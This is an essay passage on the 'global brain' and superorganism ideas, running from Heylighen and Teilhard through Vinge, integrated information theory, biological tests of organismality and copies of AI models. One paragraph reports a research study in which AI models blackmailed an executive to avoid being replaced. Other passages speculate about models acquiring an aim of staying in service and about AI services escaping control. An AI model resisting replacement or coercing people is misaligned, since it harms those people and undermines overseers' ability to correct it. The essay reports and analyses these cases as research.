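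In 2012 Heylighen and colleagues founded the Global Brain Institute at the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels, with money from the foundation of Yuri Milner, an investor who had bought large stakes in Facebook and Twitter. The institute gave the global brain idea a staff and a research programme. Its main theoretical proposal, "challenge propagation", extends the mechanism of the word game. A challenge is any problem or opportunity that prompts somebody to act. It spreads through the network as each person or program deals with the part it can handle and passes on the rest. For example, someone reports a fault in a piece of free software, a stranger finds the bad line of code, and a third person writes the repair.

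This is a fair description of how free software gets repaired, but it explains less about which challenges spread. Someone will repair a fault that annoys thousands of programmers sooner than one that affects a few people who can't write code, and the theory needs to account for that difference before it can describe a brain that decides for humanity.

### What the parts of a brain correspond to

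Heylighen's writings give people two different roles. In his 1997 comparison they are the cells of the social body. In the learning web, he and Bollen treat the network as the thing that learns, while its "environment of users selects what is adequate", which makes people its trainers rather than part of its brain. The difference affects whose goals the network serves. If people are the cells, one can at least hope that the whole serves them. But a network trained by its users will come to serve whatever they reward with clicks, and people often click on things they later regret spending time on.

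Ownership has no counterpart in a brain, but it mattered even in the small experiment. Bollen and Heylighen owned the program. They chose the bonuses for transitivity and symmetry, which they called largely arbitrary, and decided that each page would show ten words. On average, only about one visitor in four asked to see ten more, so whoever sorted the list largely determined what people saw. A company running the same program could quietly add 5 to the strength of any link that an advertiser paid for. In the paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards the advertisers. Google began selling advertisements beside its results two years later.

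The brain metaphor also fits conflicts of interest badly, because the cells of a body carry nearly the same genes and a neuron has nothing to gain by misleading its neighbour. Heylighen admits the difference, and in 1997 he compared society to a slime mould or a sponge, whose cells can live singly as well as together. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that conformity could restrain cheats. In Heylighen's account, a cheat is usually "a minority of one", and the majority presses him to follow its rules.

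But in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) also argues that the global brain owes its intelligence to diversity, since a network of people who all made the same choices would be no smarter than one of them. The two ideas are compatible if people share a few rules and disagree about everything else, as drivers keep to the same side of the road on their way to different places. The pressure he describes, however, affects beliefs and morals as well as rules. It also depends on people knowing what the majority thinks, and someone who runs ten thousand fake accounts can create a false majority.

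### What proponents expected

Heylighen's utopia was practical. He began with the Brussels transport company's website, which from 2001 could find the quickest combination of tram, bus and walking between two addresses. He proposed adding the traveller's live position, automatic payment, vans that went wherever people were waiting, and fares that rose with current pollution levels. People in many cities can now do most of this by phone, though pollution-based fares are still rare. He expected similar gains in trade, medicine and the settling of disputes, and free access to all of humanity's knowledge. Wikipedia is the best evidence for the hope of free knowledge. By 2010 its volunteers had written more than three million articles in English alone, which anyone with an internet connection could read.

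Heylighen was much less successful at predicting who would hold power. He expected dominant companies and governments to lose the ability to impose their rules on internet users. In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, where it handled about 90% of American queries. On privacy, Heylighen answered that a learning network needed only the collective frequency of clicks, and that each person's profile could stay on their own computer. The design was feasible, but advertising companies had every reason to keep the profiles on their own servers, a motive that brain science would not have led anyone to look for.

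People who thought of the network as a brain could easily miss manipulation, because they saw a strengthened link as something the network had learned. In 2003 a small group of bloggers agreed to link the words "miserable failure" to the official biography of President George W. Bush, and Google soon listed that page first for anyone who searched for the phrase.

Heylighen disagreed with people who feared that the global brain would escape control. He wrote that it was not a separate creature that could refuse orders, and that it would cease to exist if people decided to stop using it. That is true if everyone leaves together, but a person who leaves alone loses touch with friends, customers and perhaps an employer, while the network keeps running.

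## The idea that a network could wake up

Heylighen thought of the global brain as something people keep running by using it. Other writers have expected the network to become a mind by itself once it has enough parts and connections. They often say it will "wake up", which suggests the mind is already there and only needs rousing.

In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), Teilhard de Chardin described a layer of thought that he believed was spreading over the earth, above the layer of living things, and called it the "noosphere". He held that consciousness rises with complexity everywhere in nature, so humanity as a whole should become more conscious as radio, television and the first electronic computers drew people closer together. He welcomed this and expected it to greatly increase sympathy. He even found unemployment reassuring, because machines were freeing people to think and do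 research. The process would end, perhaps millions of years later, in a single focal point of reflection for the whole species.

The British writer Peter Russell updated this vision and made it less theological in *The Global Brain* (1982). He hoped that better communication and a spiritual awakening would together create a collective consciousness, and feared that without them humanity would become a cancer on the planet.

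Arthur C. Clarke, a British science fiction writer, gave a darker version of the idea in "Dial F for Frankenstein". In the story, satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into one system, which comes to life. Markoff's *The Coming Superbrain* (2009) compares the system's behaviour to that of a newborn baby and describes the chaos that follows as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the story appeared in the January 1964 issue of *Playboy* and helped to inspire Tim Berners-Lee, who later invented the Web.

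In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, turned the idea from fiction into a forecast. He listed four ways in which an intelligence greater than any human's might appear. One was that "large computer networks (and their associated users)" would wake up, and he thought the internet might do so before anything else did. He expected the event to surprise even the researchers involved. People would then lose control, because such an intelligence would not be their tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also described a future in which computer hardware stopped improving and nothing woke up.

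### The argument in premises

These writers disagree about what would follow an awakening, and most of them hedge. But the expectation rests on reasoning of roughly this form:

1. A brain is a large network of simple units, none of which has a mind.
2. Simple units produce a mind when there are enough of them and they are closely enough connected.
3. The internet is as large and as connected as a brain, or soon will be.
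4. The internet will therefore become a mind.
5. A mind has purposes of its own, so the internet will have purposes that nobody gave it.

The claim about brains is roughly true, though neurons are more complex than it suggests. In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial neural network needed between five and eight layers to reproduce the output of one cortical neuron. Vinge knew that some researchers suspected neurons were this complex. If they were right, he wrote, the computers of the time might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion.

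People are a worse match for neurons, and Teilhard de Chardin saw the difficulty. In a brain, thought comes from fibres that do not think, whereas in humanity each unit is already "an autonomous center of reflection". A network of people therefore already contains billions of minds, and the comparison with neurons gives no reason to expect another. He admitted that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared, but he pointed to ideas, such as evolution and the atom, that people had worked out together and nobody could have developed alone. This is good evidence that groups can do more than individuals, but he had little else to show that groups are conscious.

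### Ten billion units

Russell supported the claim about size with a numerical coincidence. A simple cell contains about ten billion atoms, and the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, contains about ten billion nerve cells, so he suggested that ten billion people in close contact might also form something new. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, extended the argument to include computers as well as people. The match depends heavily on what is counted. According to one of their footnotes, the figure for the cell, a bacterium, leaves out its water, which adds another 40 billion molecules, or 120 billion atoms.

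Heylighen dismisses the numerical argument as a coarse analogy, and objects that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, far more than the earth is likely to have people. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Russell was counting only the cortex, which has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons by more recent counts. But Russell's argument is also weakened by the fact that nearly all of the other 70 billion are in the cerebellum, and people born without a cerebellum are clumsy in movement and speech but plainly conscious. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. There seems to be no particular number of neurons at which a mind appears.

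The world's population passed eight billion in 2022, about six billion people were online by 2025, and there are well over ten billion connected devices. If numbers alone could make a network wake up, it should have happened by now. A believer can answer that nobody would notice. Mayer-Kress and Barczys ask whether people inside a global brain could sense it at all, and quote Russell's image of a cell that always gets what it needs from the blood and thinks a god is answering its prayers. By that standard, a parcel that arrives on time is evidence of a global brain, but a competent delivery company would also explain it.

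Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected a sudden change once the network passed a threshold that depended on how many nodes it had, how many connections each node had, what type the connections were, and how active the network was. They gave no value for the threshold, but they predicted signs of its approach. Traffic would fluctuate over a wider range of frequencies, as brain waves do while a child grows up. Activity in distant places would also briefly synchronise, as the activity of groups of neurons does when an animal perceives something.

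Some writers on the global brain thought they might have seen an example of synchrony in the cracking of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that protected a coded message. Some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries worked together for eight months to factor it. But a few people had organised the project, picking the challenge, distributing the software and collecting the results, so the coordination can be explained without a global brain.

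Mayer-Kress made a bolder claim in *Emergence of Global Brains in CyberSpace*. If messages made the round trip between members of a linked group in under 200 milliseconds on average, the members' activity would seem simultaneous and would "create the basis of new modes of global consciousness". In 1994 the round trip from the United States took about 300 milliseconds to Germany and 500 to Japan. A video call between London and New York now easily meets the condition, yet the people on it remain as separate as before. The threshold is usefully specific, but "the basis of new modes" is so vague that no outcome could count against the claim.

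### Emergence as an explanation

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized this way of reasoning in a 2007 essay, "The Futility of Emergence". He accepted that intelligence arises from neurons but objected to offering emergence as the explanation of how it arises. He suggested deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence such as "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing", and argued that the sentence would predict exactly as much without it. Replacing the word with "magical", he added, would leave people feeling equally well informed.

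Some claims about emergence are backed by models. A simulation of drivers who brake a little late produces a traffic jam that creeps backward. Physicists who describe freezing as a collective change in many molecules can also calculate when it will happen. Mayer-Kress and Barczys borrowed the idea of a sudden transition from physics but gave no equation for the point at which it would occur. Heylighen, who agrees with them on most things, makes a similar criticism. He accuses writers who expect a higher consciousness to emerge of "wishful thinking", as if more communication were enough to produce a global brain.

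### Why wiring matters more than size

Sleep gives a cleaner test of the claim that size and connection produce a mind, because a person has the same neurons and connecting fibres asleep as awake. In 2005 Marcello Massimini, Giulio Tononi and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to one spot on volunteers' heads and recorded the brain's response. When the volunteers were awake, activity spread from that spot to areas several centimetres away. In deep sleep the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not spread. A mind evidently also needs activity in one part to affect other parts, not just connections between them.

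Tononi had already built integrated information theory on this idea, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch became its best-known advocate. The theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), roughly how much the state of a whole system determines about its own past and future beyond what its parts determine separately. To find Φ, one looks for the division of the system that loses the least. Suppose unit A sends signals to unit B, and B sends none back. B has no influence on A, so cutting the connection in that direction loses nothing and Φ is zero. If B also signals to A, a cut in either direction loses something, and Φ is above zero. For the same reason, a network whose signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, even if it has a billion units. The cerebellum also scores low, because its many small modules work largely independently.

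In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, Koch estimated that the internet had about 10,000 times as many transistors as a brain has synapses. He added that this comparison meant little without knowing how integrated the network was, and that computers on the internet connect only briefly to exchange packets of data. He still thought it felt like something to be the internet. Two years later he and Tononi argued that a conventional digital computer would experience next to nothing, whatever program it ran, because of how its circuits are wired.

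Under their theory, a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts. If a network absorbed its users so thoroughly that its Φ exceeded theirs, they would lose their separate consciousness, whereas Teilhard expected everyone to share in a general heightening of consciousness.

Integrated information theory remains disputed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a person while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent, and Tononi accepted the result. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* the results of a test on 256 people that supporters of the theory and of a rival had agreed on in advance. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex while a person saw something, but the researchers did not find it. Some of the rival theory's predictions also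 failed. The case against counting neurons does not depend on Φ, because the examples of the sleeper and the cerebellum are enough to support it.

### Could a country be conscious?

In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel addresses materialists, who hold that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised. They generally agree that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens with very different bodies would be too. Schwitzgebel asks them to imagine aliens whose bodies come in detachable pieces that communicate by light signals, and others whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If these creatures talked, planned and grieved as people do, he argues, denying them consciousness because their parts were separate or were themselves animals would be mere prejudice.

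Schwitzgebel points to the United States, whose parts, hundreds of millions of people, exchange vast amounts of information. The country takes in resources, guards its borders, monitors and describes itself, and responds to threats, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. A materialist who accepts that rabbits and strange aliens are conscious has trouble saying what the country lacks. Schwitzgebel allows that readers may prefer to give up materialism or look for a principle that excludes countries.

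Tononi holds that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts, so a country could not be conscious while its citizens were. Schwitzgebel finds this implausible, because a change in the organisation around them could then make citizens lose consciousness while they went on talking and behaving exactly as before. Another objection to the idea of a conscious country is that its apparent plans are only the plans of its officials and voters. Whether that is always so depends on the tests for collective agency, which are separate from the question of consciousness.

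Schwitzgebel's argument is the best support available for the idea that a network of people could be conscious, but it does little to justify the expectation that one will wake up. It relies on what a system does, not on the number ten billion, and it identifies no moment of waking. If the United States is conscious, it probably was before anyone had connected two computers, and its citizens never noticed. They had good reason to worry about what the country did, whether or not it was conscious.

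### Three events in one phrase

When a person wakes up, they become conscious, regain various abilities, and start wanting things again, all within a few seconds. Clarke's telephone network also acquires all three at once, but a system can have some without the others. A newborn baby is conscious and wants milk but can do almost nothing. A search engine can pick one page out of billions but has no desires. The roundworm *C. elegans* steers towards the smell of food with 302 neurons, so pursuing something takes far fewer than ten billion units.

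In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the internet might "wake up" by becoming superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He noted the objection that machine intelligence is hard enough to achieve through deliberate engineering, so it is not credible that it would arise by accident. He found it more plausible that many people would improve search, data formats and software agents over many years until one last addition produced something far more intelligent. But that, he said, amounts to building artificial intelligence.

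Later developments have mostly supported the engineers' view. A language model has all its units and connections before training, but the connection strengths are random and it produces gibberish. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model's score on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while the network stayed the same size. The model also began to recheck and correct its own steps without being shown how.

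Russell and Mayer-Kress were right that size matters, since larger networks generally learn more from training, and the self-correction can fairly be called emergent. Vinge was right that abilities can surprise the people who produce them. But DeepSeek's staff chose the problems and the reward, and the training ran on the company's own machines. The internet has contributed to such models mainly by supplying the text they learn from, which makes it more like the library that Otlet and Wells planned than like a brain.

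There is much less evidence on consciousness. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose checking each system for features that the main scientific theories treat as signs of consciousness. The results can raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, but they cannot settle the question while the theories disagree. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic (2025) inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into the company's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best of them detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that a model can sometimes monitor its own internal states, though this ability may or may not come with any feeling.

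The argument that a network could wake up assumes that it would acquire goals, which is the event that matters most for safety. Babies want milk because their ancestors had to seek food to survive, but a telephone network has no such ancestors. Hibbard, in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, expected intelligent and conscious machines to "evolve naturally" in the internet's servers, but evolution produces drives like hunger only among things that copy themselves and compete to survive. Computer worms do copy themselves, though so far people have written them.

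Training can produce goals without a network waking up. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by having each handle email at a simulated firm. ("Misalignment" means a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its makers or users intended.) In one test, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. Still, each run needed only one trained program with a job and an email account. The developers had not asked for blackmail, but they had trained the models and could change that training, whereas Vinge's surprise awakening gives people no such way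 to intervene.

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider reworks the older argument to start from trained systems. She calls today's language models "savant systems", far better than people at some things and much worse at others. She expects them to join with search engines, apps and connected devices to form one or more global brains that evolve goals and include people as nodes that send and receive information. She worries most that AI services with different owners may organise themselves into a larger system that nobody designed and that methods for controlling a single model would miss.

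This is a better argument than Russell's because it begins with parts that already have the abilities. Its weak point is the step from services that exchange information to a whole with goals. An airline's booking system and a hotel's can exchange data without sharing a goal. Schneider thinks a global brain is likely within five to ten years, and that it is hard to tell whether one already exists because it could have hidden capacities. To find one, observers would have to see the services jointly pursuing a goal that none of their owners or users had asked for, and changing their methods when someone obstructed them.

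## Society and its machines as a superorganism

Biologists have argued for more than a century about when many separate creatures count as one, and their tests can be applied to people and machines as well as to ants. In an early landmark, *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), Wheeler defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for getting food, producing offspring like itself, and protecting itself and its offspring. He called the ant colony a true organism, in which the queen corresponds to the reproductive cells and the sterile workers to the rest of the body. If someone removes all the workers from a young colony, a well-nourished queen raises a new brood to replace them, much as a newt regrows a lost leg. Such repairs can also go wrong. When the larvae of a parasitic beetle eat much of the brood, the ants try to make up the loss by turning young queens into workers, but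 they start too late and get insects that are useless as either.

Wheeler found no ruler in the ant colony. He also listed human society as a real organism, although he gave evidence only for ants.

Twyman and Gardner's *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (2026) credits him with the word "superorganism". The idea lost support in 1966, when the American biologist George Williams pointed out that a trait may benefit a group without having evolved for the group's sake. A herd of deer may escape wolves because each deer runs fast to save itself. Sacrifices for the group should be rare, because members who benefit without making the sacrifice leave more offspring.

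In 1989 the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober answered in "Reviving the Superorganism" that the genes in a body could also compete with one another. The genes mostly cooperate because each has the same chance of getting into the next generation. Wilson and Sober argued that a group whose members all do equally well deserves the same status as a body.

### Two tests from biology

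Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, define an organism by near-unanimous cooperation, meaning that its parts cooperate a lot and have hardly any conflict. Strangers in a lift don't qualify because they do little for one another, and neither does a parliament, because its members often fight as well as cooperate. The parts do not have to touch, share genes or belong to the same species, so the test is easy to apply to machines, though it leaves open how much conflict is too much.

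In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen set a harder test by asking when natural selection shapes a group as if it were an agent trying to leave as many offspring as possible. They split selection into the effects of differences between groups and within them. Suppose two colonies each have ten insects. Helpers give up some of their own reproduction to benefit their whole colony, and shirkers do nothing for it.

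| | Colony A | Colony B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 8, with 1.2 offspring each | 2, with 0.6 offspring each |
| Shirkers | 2, with 1.4 offspring each | 8, with 0.8 offspring each |
| Average offspring | 1.24 | 0.76 |

Colony A does better because it has more helpers, and this alone would raise the helpers' share of the population by 7.2 percentage points. Inside each colony, shirkers outbreed helpers, which would lower that share by 3.2 points. Together, these effects raise the helpers' share from 50% to 54% in the next generation.

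Wilson and his colleagues would call this group adaptation, since selection between groups is stronger than selection within them. Gardner and Grafen disagree because part of the selection still works against the colony, so asking what would be best for the colony will not reliably predict how the insects evolve.

Gardner and Grafen find that treating a group as an agent is fully justified only when its members are clones. It is partly justified when something, such as policing, gives every member the same expected number of offspring. Selection then cannot work inside the group, but the group can get stuck with a poor design, because an improvement might need several members with different new genes and nothing brings those members together. If members differ genetically and compete, treating the group as an agent is not justified. Gardner and Grafen add that policing cannot itself be an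 adaptation of the group, because the group only becomes a unit once the policing works.

Few real colonies strictly pass the newer test for a superorganism. Twyman and Gardner extend the proof to colonies with one queen and sterile workers, but it fails if workers can reproduce or several queens share a nest. Biologists have found single queens with a complete monopoly on reproduction only among some stingless bees and ants. Wheeler regarded a nest with forty or fifty queens as one large, flourishing organism. He also thought that a worker who began to lay eggs after losing her queen was helping the colony to heal, whereas under the newer test she is a potential rival. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, describe workers that try to produce sons and other workers that often stop them. Gardner and Grafen still accept honeybees as close enough, because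 policing by workers removes almost all the competition within the colony.

### From ants to refineries

In *Metaman* (1993), the American biophysicist Gregory Stock described humanity and its technology together as a superorganism. He compared people to cells and libraries to memory, and expected people to merge gradually with their machines. He thought the superorganism would get better at overcoming floods and famines. The reviewer Patric Hedlund responded by pointing to the wars then under way in the former Yugoslavia.

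The French scientist Joël de Rosnay called his planetary organism the "cybiont" and, in *The Symbiotic Man* (1995), described people as living in symbiosis with it. Symbiosis is a close association between different organisms, such as a clownfish and a sea anemone. For anyone worried about whose goals the whole would serve, this is more useful than Stock's comparison of people to cells, because a symbiotic partner, unlike a cell, has a separate life that the association can make worse.

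Heylighen wanted something more exact. He started from *Living Systems* (1978), in which the American scientist James Grier Miller listed the functions that he thought every living system performs, from a cell to a society. Some of the matches for handling matter and information are these:

| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in material | Eating, drinking, breathing | Mining, harvesting, pumping |
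| Converting it | Digestive system, lungs | Refineries, processing plants |
| Distributing it | Heart and blood vessels | Transport networks |
| Removing waste | Kidneys, bowels, lungs | Sewers, rubbish dumps, chimneys |
| Carrying signals | Nerves | Communication media |

The functions are so general that even a cruise ship performs them. It takes in food and fuel, burns them, pipes water to every cabin and pumps out sewage, but nobody thinks it is alive. Heylighen rules out the ship by adding a requirement from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living system produces its own components. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A ship cannot make its own engines or sailors, but a society uses its people, tools and buildings to make more of them. Countries import much of what they need, so Heylighen concludes that only global society meets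 this requirement.

Maturana and Varela also required a living system to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane, and they would have limited the concept to biological organisms. Heylighen replies that the atmosphere and the earth's crust give society a ready-made boundary, just as a hermit crab borrows a shell. But a hermit crab also grows an outer covering of its own. The atmosphere surrounds forests and mosquitoes too, so it doesn't mark where society ends.

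His other answer is that police, courts and armies form an immune system that tells insiders from outsiders. They do draw a line, but people disagree about where it should go, and a government can move it by calling its critics terrorists. No single police force draws it for the whole world.

Treating the whole globe as the organism also makes the evolutionary test harder to pass. There is only one global society, so selection cannot act on differences between societies. If the colony example had only one colony, the gain of 7.2 points would vanish and only the competition inside the colony would remain. Heylighen describes evolution inside the network, where firms and other parts adapt to one another. That could easily make trade faster and cheaper, but it gives little reason to expect the parts to protect the whole.

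He argues that reproduction is not essential, since nobody would deny that a childless aunt is alive. That is fair, but her cells work together because they come from a long line of bodies that did reproduce.

### Cells in a totalitarian body

Heylighen says the most common objection to the superorganism idea is that it would make people cells in a totalitarian body. He replies that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein were selfish rulers of an ancient kind, and that integration restrains such people by making every organisation depend on others. He adds that Soviet planning lacked the feedback that every organism needs. He thinks a society of identical, obedient members, like the Borg of *Star Trek*, would be very inefficient.

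The claim about efficiency comes from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, who showed that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. No central office can match the variety of what millions of people do, so a well-run system leaves most decisions to its parts. Heylighen gives the example of a hospital that hires a cleaning firm. The managers specify which rooms must be clean and to what standard, and the firm decides how to clean them.

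In this example, the cleaners choose the method but someone else chooses the task. People who fear becoming cells in a superorganism mostly fear losing their say over the task, and Ashby's law does not guarantee them that say. A superorganism could give its members great freedom over method and still set their tasks.

Feedback can help a government control people as well as supply them. Better feedback would have helped Soviet planners produce the right number of shoes, but it would also have helped the secret police. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. Officials could therefore learn what people were unhappy about while making it harder for them to organise.

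Heylighen also relied on what he saw as a trend towards more freedom and democracy, a reasonable reading of the late twentieth century. But Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries, reported in 2025 that freedom had declined worldwide for the nineteenth year in a row. In 2024 it fell in 60 countries and rose in 34. Billions of people came online over those nineteen years. The decline may have had other causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that integration naturally widens freedom.

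He allows that hermits and small communes could stay outside but expects few people to want to. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, offers evidence that leaving has long been difficult. Hunter-gatherer bands had perhaps two to four occupations, so a few members could start a new band. The first cities had more than ten, and a current American list has 5,412. Since cities appeared, specialists have depended on so many others that almost no group has been able to leave and survive entirely alone. Carmel suggests that human society is turning into a higher-level individual, as single cells once turned into animals.

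But these figures measure dependence, which can exist without common interests, as when a prisoner depends on the guards for every meal. The figures do support the conclusion that people cannot rely on leaving to keep control and need other means, such as elections, courts and competing suppliers.

### How the forecasts turned out

Heylighen conceded that a looser theory of globalisation could explain most of the trends he described, but he thought the superorganism model was better because it gave specific predictions. In 2007 he expected most of these to come true within 10 to 20 years. If several failed, he wrote, people should abandon the model.

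He predicted an automated network for delivering goods, which would be society's version of the body's circulation. Robots would load containers, and conveyor belts in tunnels under the streets would carry them to the basement of each house and take the waste away. Engineers in the Netherlands were already testing prototypes. Nearly twenty years later, no city has such a network. Automation went into warehouses instead. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but people in vans still bring most parcels to the door.

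His prediction that computers would acquire an immune system, one that distinguishes the body's own activity from an intruder's, held up much better. Many security programs now learn what normal activity looks like on a company's computers and flag anything unusual. The British firm Darktrace sold its product as the "Enterprise Immune System". The protection is patchier than a body's because each organisation buys its own. In September 2025, a cyberattack forced Jaguar Land Rover to stop making cars for about five weeks.

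The evidence on a global consensus about values is mixed. Heylighen used the death penalty as an example of a disagreement that discussion might settle. In December 2007 the United Nations General Assembly voted 104 to 54 to call for a halt to executions, and in December 2024 it did so by 130 to 32. Yet Amnesty International recorded 1,518 executions outside China in 2024, the most since 2015. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Heylighen also expected bodies such as the World Health Organization to become more important, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO.

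The model is therefore doubtful by its author's own rule. Biology gave security engineers a useful idea, but they could use it without believing that society was an organism. The tunnels, which came most directly from the anatomy, are the clearest failure.

### A company and the internet

A company's staff cooperate closely, but they also compete for promotion, disagree with the owners about pay, and leave for better jobs. A company therefore fails Queller and Strassmann's test for most of its life. Even a firm of five lawyers who share the profits equally has some conflict, since each would gain by going home early while the others worked. If pay takes the place of offspring, the firm fails the stricter test too, because what is best for one lawyer still differs from what is best for all five.

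Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual organismality*, argue that whether a group counts as an organism can also depend on its context. For example, a firm close to bankruptcy may unite for a few months and then return to disputes over bonuses. A company can still have goals of its own, as the hiring committee with the compromise candidate did.

The internet fits the idea of a superorganism less well. Its networks cooperate by using the same rules for passing data, but their owners compete for customers, and some users attack others. Peters (2019) argues in *Wiring the global brain* that accounts of a global superorganism are incomplete unless they consider who owns the cables. He reports that undersea cables partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had increased eightfold in five years.

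The parts can also separate. In June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel, the Iranian government cut most of its people off from the global internet, which kept working elsewhere.

### Many copies of one AI model

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, all with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The copies resemble clones, which pass even the strict test, but clones have common interests because of natural selection. A gene that makes an insect help its identical sister helps copies of that gene spread, so selection favours clones that treat one another's offspring as their own.

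Developers usually train a model by scoring its work on each task and adjusting the weights to raise the score. Helping other copies, or causing more of them to exist, usually does not raise a copy's score. Training therefore improves the model's work on separate tasks, which is different from improving what thousands of copies achieve together.

Copies of a model share a way of responding to situations, but their situations differ. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both ask the same model to negotiate the rent for them. Each copy has learned to help its user, so one tries to raise the rent and the other tries to lower it. They have the same weights and, in a sense, the same goal, "help my user", but "my user" refers to different people. Identical twins who work as lawyers can likewise end up on opposite sides of a case.

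Copies could still come to share a goal. Training might accidentally produce an aim that does not depend on who the user is, such as keeping the model in service, and every copy would then have that aim whatever its task. Developers could also train copies in teams and give each member the team's score. This arrangement would resemble groups in which policing has removed competition between members.

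If one person sets copies of a model to find errors in different parts of the same program, the copies might pass Queller and Strassmann's test while the job lasts. Strassmann and Queller (2010), in *The Social Organism: Congresses, Parties, and Committees*, add that an organism does not belong to any larger group as unified as itself. By that rule, if the set of copies were as unified as each copy, the set would be the organism. If the copies worked for rival clients the next day, they would no longer form an organism, even though their weights were the same.

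Copies of a model can also fail together without sharing a goal. A document that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, much as blight destroyed Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s, when most of the poor grew a single variety. A developer can correct such a fault by retraining the model and replacing every copy, unless it has published the weights, because it cannot replace the copies that other people run on their own machines.

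## The hive and the swarm

The phrase "hive mind" can mean either an absolute dictatorship or a kind of anarchy. Real ant nests and beehives look much more like anarchy.

### One will

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) wrote that people who modeled their society on the ant colony would live in a fascist state, where rulers stayed rulers, soldiers stayed soldiers, and everyone trained from birth for a fixed job. He thought many Americans secretly wanted something like this. One of his examples was a laboratory head who gives each assistant a single problem and resents any thinking beyond it.

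Wiener's objection was partly anatomical. An insect rebuilds much of its nervous system when it changes from grub to adult, and he doubted that precise memories could survive this. Insects also get oxygen by diffusion through narrow tubes, which is very slow over long distances, so their bodies and brains stay small. He concluded that an ant is like a computer whose instructions are all on tape before it starts. He wrote that people can spend 40% of their lives learning, and that a person who has to repeat one task forever "will not even be a good ant".

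Wiener underrated how flexible ants are. Desert ants memorise landmarks on their way to food, and the American biologist Deborah Gordon found that harvester ants clearing the nest switched to foraging when she put out extra seeds. But his warning still holds, because it depends on human abilities.

The best-known hive with one will is fictional. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* introduced the Borg in 1989 as part-machine beings who share one mind and absorb every people they conquer. At first the Borg had no leader. In a 1990 episode, they capture the captain of the *Enterprise* and connect him to themselves, and his crew stops a Borg ship by using him to send it an order to sleep. The link that made the Borg strong also let one false order reach them all. The 1996 film *First Contact* added a queen whom the heroes could talk to and kill, and her drones stop working when she dies.

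Heylighen bases his case against a Borg-like society on Ashby's law that control needs variety. If every drone on a ship knows only how to fight fires, the drones cannot handle a leak or a power failure. This is a good argument against members who all behave alike, but a weak one against members who all serve one will, since a chess player pursues a single purpose with pieces that move in six different ways. The Borg even gain variety by taking over the skills of everyone they absorb.

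### Nobody in charge

The opposite picture owes a great deal to Kelly, who kept bees. In *Out of Control*, Kelly (1994) grouped ant colonies, brains, economies and the internet together as systems whose members respond to their neighbours and local conditions without central direction. He thought such swarms could adapt to conditions nobody had planned for, evolve, survive the loss of members, keep building on what they had already built, and produce novelty. But he also thought they waste effort, start slowly, and are hard to control, predict or understand. His example of waste was an ant colony moving to a new nest, in which some workers carry the eggs there while others carry them back.

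Kelly compared guiding a swarm to herding sheep. The shepherd cannot give the flock orders, but he can exploit its fear of wolves by sending in a dog. Kelly recommended "clockware", his name for ordinary step-by-step machinery, for jobs that need tight control, and "swarmware" for jobs that need adaptability. He expected most machines to mix the two. He also predicted that people would accept less adaptable robots to stop them from going off on their own.

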